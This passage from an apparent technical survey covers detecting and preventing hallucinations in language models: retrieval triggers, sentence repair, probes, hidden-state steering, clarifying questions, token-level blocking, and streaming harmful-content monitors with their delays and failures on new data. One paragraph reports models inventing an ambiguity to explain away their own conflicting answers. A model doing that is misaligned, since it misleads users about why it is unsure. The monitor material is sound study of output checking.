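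When a token scores above the threshold, DRAGIN cuts the answer at that token. It builds a query from the earlier words that received the most attention when the generator produced the token, keeping them in their original order. It then retrieves three passages from Wikipedia, and the generator continues from the cut. Because the score depends on later tokens, the generator has to write past a token before DRAGIN can flag it.

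With Llama 2 13B, DRAGIN answered 30.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, compared with 24.5% for a single search and 22.4% for a reimplementation of FLARE. To test the trigger separately, Su and colleagues gave several methods the same kind of query on IIRC, a set of questions about incomplete passages. DRAGIN's trigger scored 18.7%, compared with 17.1% for searching at every sentence and 12.8% for FLARE's trigger. A single search at the start, using the original question, scored higher than all three, at 19.6%.

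DRAGIN made 2.6 searches per question on 2WikiMultihopQA, modestly fewer than the 3.1 made when searching at every sentence. It also needs the generator's attention values, which many closed models don't provide. FLARE's poor results here may mean a probability rule that works for one model needs adjusting for another.

### Repairing each sentence

FLARE and DRAGIN search as soon as the generator seems uncertain, without first testing whether it is wrong. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, added a check between the alarm and the repair:

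1. The generator writes one sentence and lists its key details, such as names, dates and places.
2. The system scores each detail by the lowest probability among its tokens.
3. Starting with the least probable detail, the generator writes a yes-or-no question about it, and the system searches the web for an answer.
4. If the evidence contradicts the detail, the generator rewrites the sentence using that evidence.
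5. The system adds the checked sentence to the prefix, and the generator writes the next one.

In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The year passed the check but the birthplace failed, so the generator changed it to Austin, Texas.

The system uses the lowest probability because averaging can hide uncertainty. If the generator is unsure which president to name, it may give "Joe" a low probability but be almost certain that "Biden" comes next. If those probabilities were 0.3 and 0.99, the average would be about 0.65, well above the minimum of 0.3.

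Varshney and colleagues tested the method on the first five sentences of articles about 150 topics. The rate of hallucination fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. In separate tests of the two stages, the check found about 88% of hallucinations, and the repair fixed 57.6% of the detected ones. At those rates, the two stages would remove about 24 points (47.5 × 0.88 × 0.576), lowering the rate only to about 23%. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from correcting earlier sentences before generating later ones, because sentences were more likely to contain an error when an earlier one did. But a generator that knows little about a topic will also tend to make mistakes throughout, so this pattern doesn't prove that errors spread.

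Each doubtful sentence requires a series of extra model calls and web searches. Varshney and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for these steps and checking several details in parallel.

### Training the trigger

These early systems mostly rely on the generator's own probabilities, which may have become less useful as triggers. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) reports that as models get better at following instructions, the entropy of their first few tokens varies less and triggers too many searches. The gap between the two most probable tokens, and the variation among a few short samples, still distinguished the cases that needed a search from those that didn't.

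A trained trigger can use more information. In *Probing-RAG* (2024), a small generator, Gemma-2B, writes its reasoning and an answer. A probe then averages the hidden states over that text and determines whether the system searches again. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes as the generator writes. One identifies which tokens belong to the same name, date or similar item, and the other estimates whether the item is invented.

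As with deferring to an expert, the system should search only if searching would raise the chance of being right by enough to justify the extra time and computation. A prediction that the answer is wrong doesn't establish this, because the documents may lack the answer, or may lead the generator to get wrong a question it would have answered correctly. If a search must raise the chance by more than 0.1 to be justified, and would raise it only from 0.3 to 0.35, the system should not search, even though its answer is probably wrong.

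*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) trains an estimator called Internal Prober to predict how much retrieved documents would help. The generator processes the question once with the documents and once without them, and the estimator compares the hidden states before the generator writes either answer. This avoids writing two complete answers, but not the search itself. The main benefit is a better decision about whether to use the documents.

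Trained triggers also have drawbacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that they may need extra labelled data. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) warns that classifiers that predict whether a model knows the answer may not work with a different generator.

The generator can also learn to request a search itself. In *Retrieval as Generation* (2026), it writes one control token to search and another to answer. The hidden states just before these two tokens form separate clusters, so a probe could probably predict the decision before the token is written. But the clusters reflect the model's decision, which may be wrong.

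### Steering the generator

A system with access to the hidden states can try to change the answer without adding any text. *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) does this before the generator writes its first token. Its classifier averages the hidden states over the question, usually from a middle layer, and predicts whether the answer will be right.

The classifier was trained and tested on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using roughly equal numbers of questions that each model got right and wrong. Its accuracy was 66% to 77%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy usually improved when the classifier could also read the answer. With Llama 2 13B on general knowledge questions, it rose from 76.4% to 81.6%.

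If the classifier gives the question a chance of success of 0.3 or less, a second small network changes the hidden state h of the question's last token:

new h = h + g(h)

The network g learns from the same questions. When the generator answered correctly, the target is the original h, so g should add nothing. When it answered wrongly, the target is the generator's last hidden state when given the question followed by the correct answer. Training minimizes the squared distance between the new h and the target.

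GPT-4o then compared answers from the adjusted and original models. The adjusted models won at least 60% of comparisons in every case, and their average win rate was 34.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. Alnuhait and colleagues describe this as making outputs 34.4% more factual, but an answer can win by being less wrong, so the win rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers became right. GPT-4o's judgements also agreed only moderately well with human ones.

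With this method, processing 400 questions took 3.16 seconds longer on average, which is about 8 milliseconds per question, or 1.2% of the total time. However, the adjustment gives the generator no new information. It can presumably help when the generator has learned a fact but is about to give a different answer, but it can't supply a fact the generator never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

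A system can also combine steering with searching. *CtrlA* (2024) finds directions in the hidden states that correspond to honesty and confidence. It shifts the hidden states along the honesty direction to influence the answer and uses the confidence direction to decide when to search.

### Handing the question over

When neither the generator nor a search is likely to produce a good answer, the system can pass the question to a stronger model or a person. The benefit depends on how many of the rejected answers were wrong. Sedoc and colleagues, who had one model defend its answer against another's challenges in the experiment described earlier, proposed such a second stage but did not build one. Their results still set an upper limit on how much it could help.

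| Model defending its answer | Model challenging it | Answers rejected | Rejected answers that were right | Most errors a handover could fix, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 52.2% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 43% | 90.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with retries | GPT-5.5-pro | 25% | 80.0% | 5 |

With the Claude pair, almost half of the handovers would involve a wrong answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, more than nine in ten would be unnecessary, even though 97.3% of the accepted answers were right. So the accuracy of accepted answers is a poor guide to how much work a handover policy creates. The system with the stronger challenger rejected fewer right answers, but it made about 29 model calls per question, compared with about four for the Flash-Lite pair. Sending every question to the stronger model might cost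 less than making that many calls.

The real gains would be lower than these limits, since questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too. The system could instead pass the question to a human expert, who may know the answer, but the expert's time then becomes the main cost, and the user has to wait.

### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user can settle the uncertainty, because the question has more than one meaning. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two correct answers, Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. Looking up more evidence wouldn't show which one the user meant.

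In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) used repeated samples to choose the system's next step. The generator answers the question ten times, then receives all ten answers in a new prompt, with instructions to answer if they largely agree, ask the user a clarifying question if they reflect different interpretations, and abstain if they give conflicting facts. After the user replies to a clarifying question, the generator can repeat the process, this time choosing only between answering and abstaining.

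The study tested six models on 1,832 questions that people had typed into Google, more than half of them ambiguous, with another model playing the user. In ordinary use, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions. With the best prompt for each model, the two-round method raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. But this accuracy excludes questions the model abstained on, so part of the increase comes from lower coverage.

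The gain from the samples also varied between models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 63.8% with the samples, but only to 42.8% with the same choice of actions and no samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 69.8% with the samples and to 67.4% without them. A strong model may therefore get most of the benefit from an instruction that lets it ask or abstain.

Models still had difficulty deciding when to ask for clarification. Of the questions that Qwen3-14B asked users to clarify, 61% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. Models sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain their own conflicting guesses. For example, when its sampled answers named different actors for a film role, a model might ask which adaptation the user meant, although only one existed.

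Asking the user to clarify a question helps only if the generator knows the answer to the clearer question. When Baan and colleagues replaced ambiguous questions with clear versions written by people, Gemini's accuracy rose by 9.6 points, while that of the smaller Qwen3-8B rose by only 0.6 points. For Qwen3-8B, abstaining or searching would usually be more useful than asking.

### Text the user has already seen

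Many chatbots display each token as soon as the generator produces it, so an alarm may come after the user has read the mistake. Stopping then prevents further errors but leaves the first one on the screen. Even if the system removes the text, the user may still remember the mistake.

Some methods can avoid this with a short delay. FLARE can draft and check a sentence before displaying it. At 50 tokens per second, holding back a 25-token sentence takes half a second, plus the time for any search. DRAGIN would need a longer buffer, because it can go back and cut the answer at an earlier word. A gate that compares several complete answers, like Hintsanen's, can't display anything until the comparison is finished.

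If the system decides before it starts answering, it has nothing to take back, but the estimator has less information. *DRIFT* (2026) measured how much a detector improved when given more of the answer, using exam questions that need several steps of reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the detector's AUROC rose by only 4.9 points between the first 5% of the answer and the complete answer. On tasks like this, a system could act early and lose little detection accuracy, but the start of a biography may give no sign of an invented name near the end.

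If the error is already visible to the user, the system can correct or retract it openly. *Features as Rewards* treats these as separate actions and trains a probe to grade each. The system should also remove the mistake from the prefix or add the correction there, because the generator would otherwise continue from the false statement.

### When the alarm is mistaken

When an alarm is false, stopping only loses a right answer, but searching can replace it with a wrong one. On StrategyQA, the single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, so at least four questions in every hundred must have changed from right to wrong. Steering has a similar risk because changing the hidden state may alter an answer that would have been right. Alnuhait and colleagues trained the adjustment to leave such cases alone but don't report how often it failed to do so.

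Sentence repair did better with false alarms. Varshney and colleagues found that it introduced no new hallucinations when the check wrongly flagged a sentence. But the repair may also remove a doubtful detail, and deleting a correct date makes an answer less useful without making it false. The result also depends on the search engine, because a misleading page could cause both the false alarm and a wrong correction.

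Mistaken repairs matter more as generators improve. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the system flagged 70 bad answers and 90 good ones. A repair that fixes 57.6% of the flagged bad answers would fix about 40, so it reduces errors overall if it spoils fewer than 45% of the flagged good ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are bad, the same detector flags 7 bad answers and 99 good ones. The repair then fixes about 4, so spoiling 5 of the 99 good answers would leave more errors than before.

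## What gets in the way when the estimator acts on every token?

The actions described so far begin after the generator has written something suspect. An estimator can also act earlier, by checking each possible next token before the generator chooses one. This would prevent an error instead of repairing it. In a TU Wien thesis, *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Beccard (2026) tested this idea with LettucePrevent, a system whose separately trained detector has 68 million parameters.

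### A detector inside the generation loop

LettucePrevent adds a check between the generator's probabilities and its choice of token:

1. It takes the generator's most probable next tokens.
2. The detector scores each one against the source, given the answer so far.
3. The system subtracts a large penalty from the logit of every token that the detector flags as unsupported.
4. The generator picks a token using the adjusted probabilities.

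Suppose that, according to a source, a museum opened in spring, and the generator has written "The museum opened in". Its candidates for the next word are "summer" with a probability of 0.5, "spring" with 0.4 and "the" with 0.1. If the detector flags "summer", the penalty cuts its probability to almost zero, which raises "spring" to about 0.8 and "the" to about 0.2.

Beccard tried two main detectors in this loop. The first, a simple rule that rejects any number in digits that doesn't appear in the source, ran on 942 summarisation prompts from RAGTruth. The second, the model trained on RAGTruth's labels, ran on 450 test prompts. The table, from *LettucePrevent*, shows the number of errors without and with each detector.

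| Generator | Invented numbers in digits | Extra time, number rule | Unsupported spans | Extra time, trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 → 23 | 5% | 1,808 → 1,741 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 → 22 | 9% | 2,232 → 2,269 | 144% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 → 25 | 6% | 2,837 → 2,082 | 742% |

The rule removed 65% to 86% of the invented numbers. Some generators wrote numbers as words instead, and counting those words, the reduction was 52% to 65%. The trained detector made a statistically significant difference only for Llama 2, where unsupported spans fell by 26.6%. The detector added about 72 seconds to each Llama 2 answer, making it take more than eight times as long.

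Since the same loop worked well with the rule, the trained detector must cause much of the trouble. Its F1 on unsupported tokens was only 0.39, and its recall was at most 44%. If both figures come from the same setting, its precision was about 35%, so roughly two in three flags were wrong. Each wrong flag pushes the generator towards a word to which it had assigned a lower probability.

Even the Llama 2 result is uncertain, because the unsupported spans were counted by a version of LettuceDetect trained on the same corpus as the detector in the loop. The two may therefore make the same mistakes. This version also found more errors in Llama 2's answers than in Mistral's, the opposite of what would be expected from RAGTruth.

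### What the number rule misses

A rule that rejects every number absent from the source still left 22 to 25 invented digits with each generator. Beccard's most likely explanation is beam search, in which the generator keeps several partial answers at once, extends them all and retains the best. With four partial answers in progress, a number that the system suppresses in one can still appear in another.

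That explanation is incomplete, because the rule should reject the number in every partial answer. Perhaps the check covers only the most probable tokens for each partial answer, while beam search sometimes picks a less probable one. Writing a single answer at a time would avoid the problem. But beam search can't be the main reason for the trained detector's weak results, since the Qwen test of that detector didn't use it and still showed no significant improvement.

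The rule also treats correct calculations as inventions. If a source gives revenue of 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022, a generator could correctly state that revenue rose by 700 million, or 29%. Neither figure appears in the source, so the rule suppresses both. But it would allow the false statement that revenue was 2,400 million in 2022, because that number does appear. The rule therefore suits tasks that copy figures from a document, but not financial analysis.

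### Judging an unfinished answer

LettuceDetect was trained on finished answers, where it could use the words after each token. During generation, those words don't exist yet, so it has to classify tokens in unfinished answers, which its training data didn't include.

Beccard's detector is causal, so each token's score depends only on the text up to that point. One pass over a finished answer therefore trains the detector on every prefix at once. On text in progress, it had an F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.36 for the base version of LettuceDetect and 0.29 for another detector with 68 million parameters. It also took 12% and 37% less time than those two, respectively.

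A causal design isn't enough by itself. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of harmful text on complete answers, then had them judge the same kind of answers one token at a time. They also trained causal detectors with labels for both individual tokens and whole answers. The table shows F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers.

| Base model | Trained and tested on whole answers | Same detector, judging prefixes | Trained with token labels, judging prefixes |
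|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (reads both directions) | 96.4 | 93.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (causal) | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (causal) | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (causal) | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

ModernBERT, the only model that reads in both directions, lost the least performance on prefixes. The causal models had been trained to classify an answer from its last token alone, so they had not learned to classify partial answers. The largest causal model wrongly flagged 37% of harmless answers when given only prefixes, compared with 7% when given the whole answers. Training on token labels reduced the 37% to 2%.

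Training on partial answers also helps a detector react sooner. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check for harmful text after each sentence. On one benchmark, a version trained only on full answers caught 61% of harmful answers within two sentences, and adding partial answers to the training raised this to 89%. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, so part of the gain could come from the detector flagging more answers overall.

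The mismatch between training on complete answers and scoring partial ones is sometimes small. The detector in *DRIFT* was trained on complete answers, but it worked almost as well from the start of an answer as from the whole. It reads the generator's hidden states, which on exam questions may already contain most of the information it needs before the answer begins.

### When does an error begin?

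An estimator trained on prefixes needs labels that are correct for each prefix, but labels made after the text is finished may not be. Suppose a source states that Anna founded a company and her brother Lars ran it, and the generator writes "Lars founded the company". A person reading the finished sentence might mark "Lars" as the error. But when the generator wrote "Lars", the sentence could still have continued correctly with "ran the company". A detector trained on this label will penalise a name that belongs in the answer.

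RAGTruth's labels are of this kind. *LettucePrevent* reports that no known corpus of source-based answers has prefix-conditioned labels, which would judge each token using only the text written so far.

The way researchers score detectors adds to the difficulty, because token-level F1 doesn't measure whether a detector flags an error early enough to prevent it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports median hallucinated spans of six to eight tokens for the four RAGTruth generators it studied. A detector that flagged only the first token of every seven-token span would stop every error at the start, yet its token-level recall would be one in seven and its F1 only 0.25. A detector that flagged only the other six tokens would have an F1 of 0.92 but would always act too late. LettucePrevent's F1 of 0.39 therefore doesn't show how often it could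 have prevented an error. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that, in reasoning that takes many steps, good average scores over prefixes can hide incoherent behaviour at the points where an answer goes wrong or recovers.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, labelled prefixes of harmful text without deciding where the harm begins. They sampled 16 continuations of each prefix, four from each of four models. A safety model scored every completed answer from 0 to 1, and the average became the prefix's label. If the same method were applied to the example above and 4 of 16 continuations of "Lars" contained an unsupported claim, the label would be 0.25. The label for "Lars founded" might be 15/16, or about 0.94.

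The StreamGuard detector intervened by the end of the sentence where the harm began in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for a detector of the same size trained to find the exact starting point. Labelling takes a lot of computation, since covering every token of a 160-token answer would need 2,560 continuations. Labelling about every eighth token worked equally well and reduces the number to about 320.

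The method would need a change before it could label hallucinations. In a long biography, most continuations might contain an invented detail somewhere, so even a flawless opening would get a high risk score. Stopping each continuation at the end of the current sentence would tie the label more closely to the token being labeled. Mistakes by the model that judges the continuations would also carry over into the labels.

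### Different tokens for the same text

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and each family of models tends to have its own. Llama 3.1 splits "3100" into "310" and "0", while Llama 2 splits it into four single digits. For a detector trained on Llama 3.1's tokens, a prefix that ends after "3" or "31" is unlike its training data, even though the number so far is correct.

*Are you going to finish that?* (2026) shows that language models continue a prompt considerably worse when it ends partway through what would normally be one token, because the forced boundary biases their predictions. Prompts often end this way in languages that don't reliably separate words with spaces.

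Beccard trained the detector on Llama 3.1's tokens and considers tokenizer mismatch a main reason for its failure with Qwen and Mistral. The evidence for this is weak. The detector succeeded only with Llama 2, which doesn't use Llama 3.1's tokenizer either. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, against 128,000 for Llama 3.1's, and is more similar to Mistral's. The detector also ran at every token in the Llama 2 test, but skipped the steps where the generator was most confident in the other two. Running it at every token with all three generators would help separate these explanations.

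StreamGuard's results also suggest that detectors can work despite a tokenizer mismatch. Kavumba and colleagues attached their labels to the text of each prefix instead of to token positions, then used labels prepared for Llama to train Gemma and Qwen detectors. A Gemma detector with 1 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 81.3 on harmful answers, slightly above the 80.2 of a Llama detector of similar size. A smaller Gemma detector reached only 75.3, so size seemed to matter more than the tokenizer.

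Other work translates between tokenizers while the models run. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) turns one model's candidate tokens into text and splits that text with the other model's tokenizer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) matches scores by the characters each token covers. If the second model treats "3100" as one token with a log probability of −2, and the generator treats it as four, each of the four could receive −0.5. This is straightforward for finished text, but during generation the second model's token may not be complete when the first digit has to be scored.

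### The delay from each check

LettucePrevent can't choose a token until the check is finished, so the delay builds up over the whole answer. If the generator takes g milliseconds per token, a check takes d, and the system skips a share s of the checks, then

average time per token = g + (1 − s) × d

In an invented example, g is 30 ms, d is 60 ms and the answer has 200 tokens.

| | Time per token | Time for the answer |
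|---|---|---|
| No detector | 30 ms | 6.0 s |
| Check every token | 30 + 60 = 90 ms | 18.0 s |
| Skip 80% of tokens | 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 ms | 8.4 s |

LettucePrevent skips a check when the generator's top candidate has a probability above a threshold. The threshold was 0.80 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen. For Llama 2 it was 1.00, so the system never skipped a check, and one answer took 251 seconds.

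Skipping the estimator on confident tokens saves time, but the system can't catch an error that begins with one. Snel and Oh found that entropy is usually higher where a hallucination begins, which suggests that a minority of errors would begin at skipped tokens, although the signal varied greatly between answers. If 3 of 10 errors began at skipped tokens and the detector caught 44% of the others, it would catch about 3 of the 10, compared with about 4 without skipping.

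Scoring several candidates at every step takes much more computation than scoring the one token the generator has written. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of models that score other models' outputs, identifies this as a general weakness of methods that guide each token. Methods that adjust token probabilities to favour the source can be slow even without a separate detector. In tests by *SFAD* (2026), three of them ran at 52% to 82% of normal speed.

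SFAD builds on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It ran 2.48 times faster than ordinary generation and scored 85.2 for faithfulness, as measured by the automatic checker MiniCheck. Speculative decoding alone ran 2.18 times faster than ordinary generation and scored 38.5.

### Checking less often

A system can also save time by checking only at natural breaks. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) uses a probe to detect when a reasoning model starts repeating itself. The probe takes about 5 ms and a 7-billion-parameter generator takes 39 ms to write a token, so running the probe after every token would add about 13% to the total time if the generator waited for it. Running it only at paragraph breaks, about every 32 tokens, adds 0.4%. *COMPASS* (2025), which adjusts the generator's attention when the risk of hallucination is high,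 similarly reads its signals only once every few tokens.

Checking for factual errors at the end of each sentence is a useful compromise. By the end of "Lars founded the company", the detector has the whole claim and doesn't have to predict what will follow "Lars". It can check names and dates without waiting for the sentence to end, which is partly why Obeso and colleagues chose to label them.

### Checking while the generator writes

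A detector can also work at the same time as the generator. Yu and colleagues hold each sentence in a short buffer and check it while the generator writes the next one. The user sees a sentence only after it passes the check.

They estimated the delay by replaying stored answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces. Each check took 36 ms, so stopping the generator for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 ms. With the buffer, the checks added only 36 ms at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because every check except the last ran while the generator wrote the next ten tokens, which took at least 62.5 ms. At 320 tokens per second, the generator could write pieces faster than the detector could check them, and the delay rose to 102.5 ms. The user also has to wait for the generator to finish the first sentence, which takes half a second for ten tokens at 20 tokens per second.

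Kavumba and colleagues measured whether a detector could check tokens as fast as the generator produced them. They divided the time for one check, r, by the generator's time for one token, g. If r/g is below 1, the check finishes before the next token is due. If it is between 1 and 2, about one extra token may reach the user. Their detectors took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per check, while Llama 3 took 9.8 ms per token with 8 billion parameters and 99.2 ms with 70 billion. All the detectors were fast enough for both models, but the largest was only just fast enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, with a ratio of 0.97.

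Parallel checks can slow each other down. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran their observer model and a token-level detector at the same time, each on its own GPU in the same machine, the pair took 33% longer than the slower one should have taken alone.

Running the detector in parallel also means that its result arrives after the generator has chosen the token, so the system can no longer steer the generator towards a better one. The system has to discard the sentence and rewrite it, or stop. This suits a detector with many false alarms better than LettucePrevent's loop does, because the system can look up evidence before it changes anything.

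SentGuard and StreamGuard both screen for harmful content, which a detector can often recognise from the answer alone. Checking facts against a long source takes more time. HaluGate takes 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of context. At 50 tokens per second, a generator takes 500 ms to write a 25-token sentence, so the check would finish before the sentence did. At 320 tokens per second, the sentence would take only 78 ms, and the generator would have to wait for the check.

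## Why do estimators fail on new material and confident errors?

An estimator can still fail on users' questions after a developer has solved the problems of delay and unfinished text. Several of the detectors described so far lost accuracy when the task, question type or generator changed. An estimator learns whatever features separate good answers from bad ones in its training data, and those features may have little to do with whether an answer is true or supported.

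### A shortcut in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors that use a generator's internal states. The leading detector at the time was ReDeEP, which measures how much the generator's attention draws on the source and how much its layers add from training. ReDeEP's published AUROC on RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B was 0.73 to 0.75, depending on the version.

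RAGTruth combines three tasks, and Llama 2 7B hallucinated much more often on one of them. The table shows its 450 test answers.

| Task | With a hallucination | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Venue descriptions | 123 | 27 |
| Everyday questions | 52 | 98 |
| News summaries | 51 | 99 |
| All | 226 | 224 |

Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that ignores the answer and flags every venue description. It flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and leaves 197 of the 224 others alone (87.9%). For a yes-or-no score, AUROC is the average of those two shares:

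(0.544 + 0.879) ÷ 2 = 0.71

This is slightly higher than the published score for SAPLMA (0.70), about the same as the score for semantic entropy probes (0.71), and not far below ReDeEP's. The shortcut is also easy for a detector to find, because the venue prompts contain JSON data and the other prompts don't. A linear probe on Llama 2's hidden states identified the venue prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

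That result doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses the shortcut, but ReDeEP's scores on the separate tasks suggest that the shortcut helps it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | Everyday questions | Venue descriptions | News summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

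All three detectors scored higher on the mixture than on any single task. ReDeEP did worse than chance at ranking venue descriptions, although it reached 0.67 on those from the larger Llama 2 13B. The linear probe did best on every task. Its scores come from the best of many layers, which probably inflates them a little, but the results give no reason to prefer the more complicated detectors.

Dubanowska and colleagues then applied detectors fitted to RAGTruth to answers about passages from SQuAD. ReDeEP scored 0.52, SAPLMA 0.55 and the linear probe 0.51, all close to guessing. ReDeEP's performance also depends on how its settings are tuned. On Dolly, another collection of source-based answers, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

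Some of the drop may come from a different definition of error, because the labels changed along with the questions. RAGTruth's human labels follow its strict definition of faithfulness, while the SQuAD labels come from Llama 3 70B comparing each answer with a reference answer.

### Studies that found better transfer

Results on the same corpus are more encouraging for the observer method of Rathmayr and colleagues, in which a separate model reads the source and the finished answer. Their linear probes scored 0.86 to 0.87 on everyday questions, 0.86 to 0.88 on venue descriptions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries, so mixing the tasks can't account for most of the probes' performance.

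The Samsung probes read only the last token, while Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole answer. In their comparison, averaging scored 0.10 to 0.12 higher than reading the second-to-last token. They also trained on answers from all six generators at once and limited how closely the probe could fit those answers. With their largest observer, a probe using all 5,120 numbers in the hidden state scored 0.80 at the default settings. Compressing those numbers to 512 raised the score to 0.89, and stronger limits on the probe's weights worked about equally well.

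These results may also reflect a second shortcut. Each task includes answers from six generators, whose hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%, so a probe could raise its score by recognising the style of a weak generator. When Rathmayr and colleagues separated the generators, their best probe still scored between 0.81 and 0.92, but each of those scores mixes the three tasks again, so neither breakdown holds both the task and the generator fixed.

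The same probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, scoring 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The question scores may be inflated, because ChatGPT wrote the benchmark's wrong answers and deliberate mistakes can be easier to recognise than natural ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that one of its probes fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers to 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

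Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison of 22 detection methods is the broadest attempt so far to repeat earlier results under controls. They conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their results table includes one at 0.78 and one at 0.39. They used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, and one of their probes takes 49,164 numbers per answer as input. Rathmayr and colleagues had nearly 40 times as many training answers, so the failure with 400 is weak evidence of what a well-trained probe can do.

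Some of the transfer results were worse than chance. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. It usually gave right answers a higher risk score than wrong ones, so a system that used it to decide which answers to withhold would do worse than one that withheld answers at random.

The generator also affects how much more accurate a probe is than a classifier that sees only the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the two on PopQA questions, half of which the generator had answered correctly. The probe's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than the best question-only classifier's for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the advantage was only 6 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model.

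The Llama probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when Kazei moved it between three sets of factual questions without retraining. The Qwen and Gemma probes lost most of theirs. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from a stage in Llama 3's training that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. This explanation is still a guess because it rests on only three model families, but it suggests that how developers train a generator affects how easily a probe can detect its errors.

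Estimators seem to transfer best when the subject changes but the form of the answer and the definition of an error stay the same. Llama's probe transferred from one set of short factual questions to another, and the uncertainty heads described earlier transferred from biographies to descriptions of cities and films. An estimator trained on trivia will therefore probably work less well on contract summaries than on new trivia.

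The evidence that training on a wider mix of data helps is weak. The probes that Mrykhin and Malykh found unreliable on unfamiliar questions had already been trained on two question collections. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, trained a detector on one benchmark and then another, and in some runs froze the weight it gave to each layer before the second round. Both techniques sometimes reduced the loss on new benchmarks, but not consistently.

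### Errors learned from a real pattern

Even on familiar material, an estimator can miss errors that the generator makes confidently. Some of these errors come from patterns that hold in most cases but not all. If most people with a certain surname in the training text were born in Russia, the generator may state that an unfamiliar person with that surname was born there too.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted patterns like this in training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise a program picked it at random, so a higher ρ made the pattern stronger. They trained small language models on biographies of 10,000 of these people and held out others for testing.

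Suppose a model that has learned the pattern perfectly is asked where a stranger was born, and there are 100 possible cities. The table shows what its confidence signals would look like.

| Signal | No pattern (ρ = 0) | Strong pattern (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest city | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 4.61 | 0.78 |
| Chance that ten sampled answers all agree on the likeliest city | almost 0 | 35% |

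If surnames don't predict birthplace, the model spreads its probability over all the cities for people it hasn't memorised, so these answers look very different from its answers about people it has. A strong link between surname and birthplace makes the two kinds of answer look similar. Suppose about 900 of 1,000 unmemorised people with the same surname were born in the expected city. The model names that city with the same confidence for all 1,000, so no confidence threshold can separate the roughly 100 errors from the correct answers.

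Every detection method tested got worse as ρ rose, including measures of token probability and entropy, a score based on attention, and a linear probe on the hidden states. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented biographies to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. Training models to decline questions about unknown people also became less effective, and larger models were no better.

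Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simplified setting. Each case has a label of +1 or −1. Where the pattern holds, 99% of cases share a label, so the average label has a size of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

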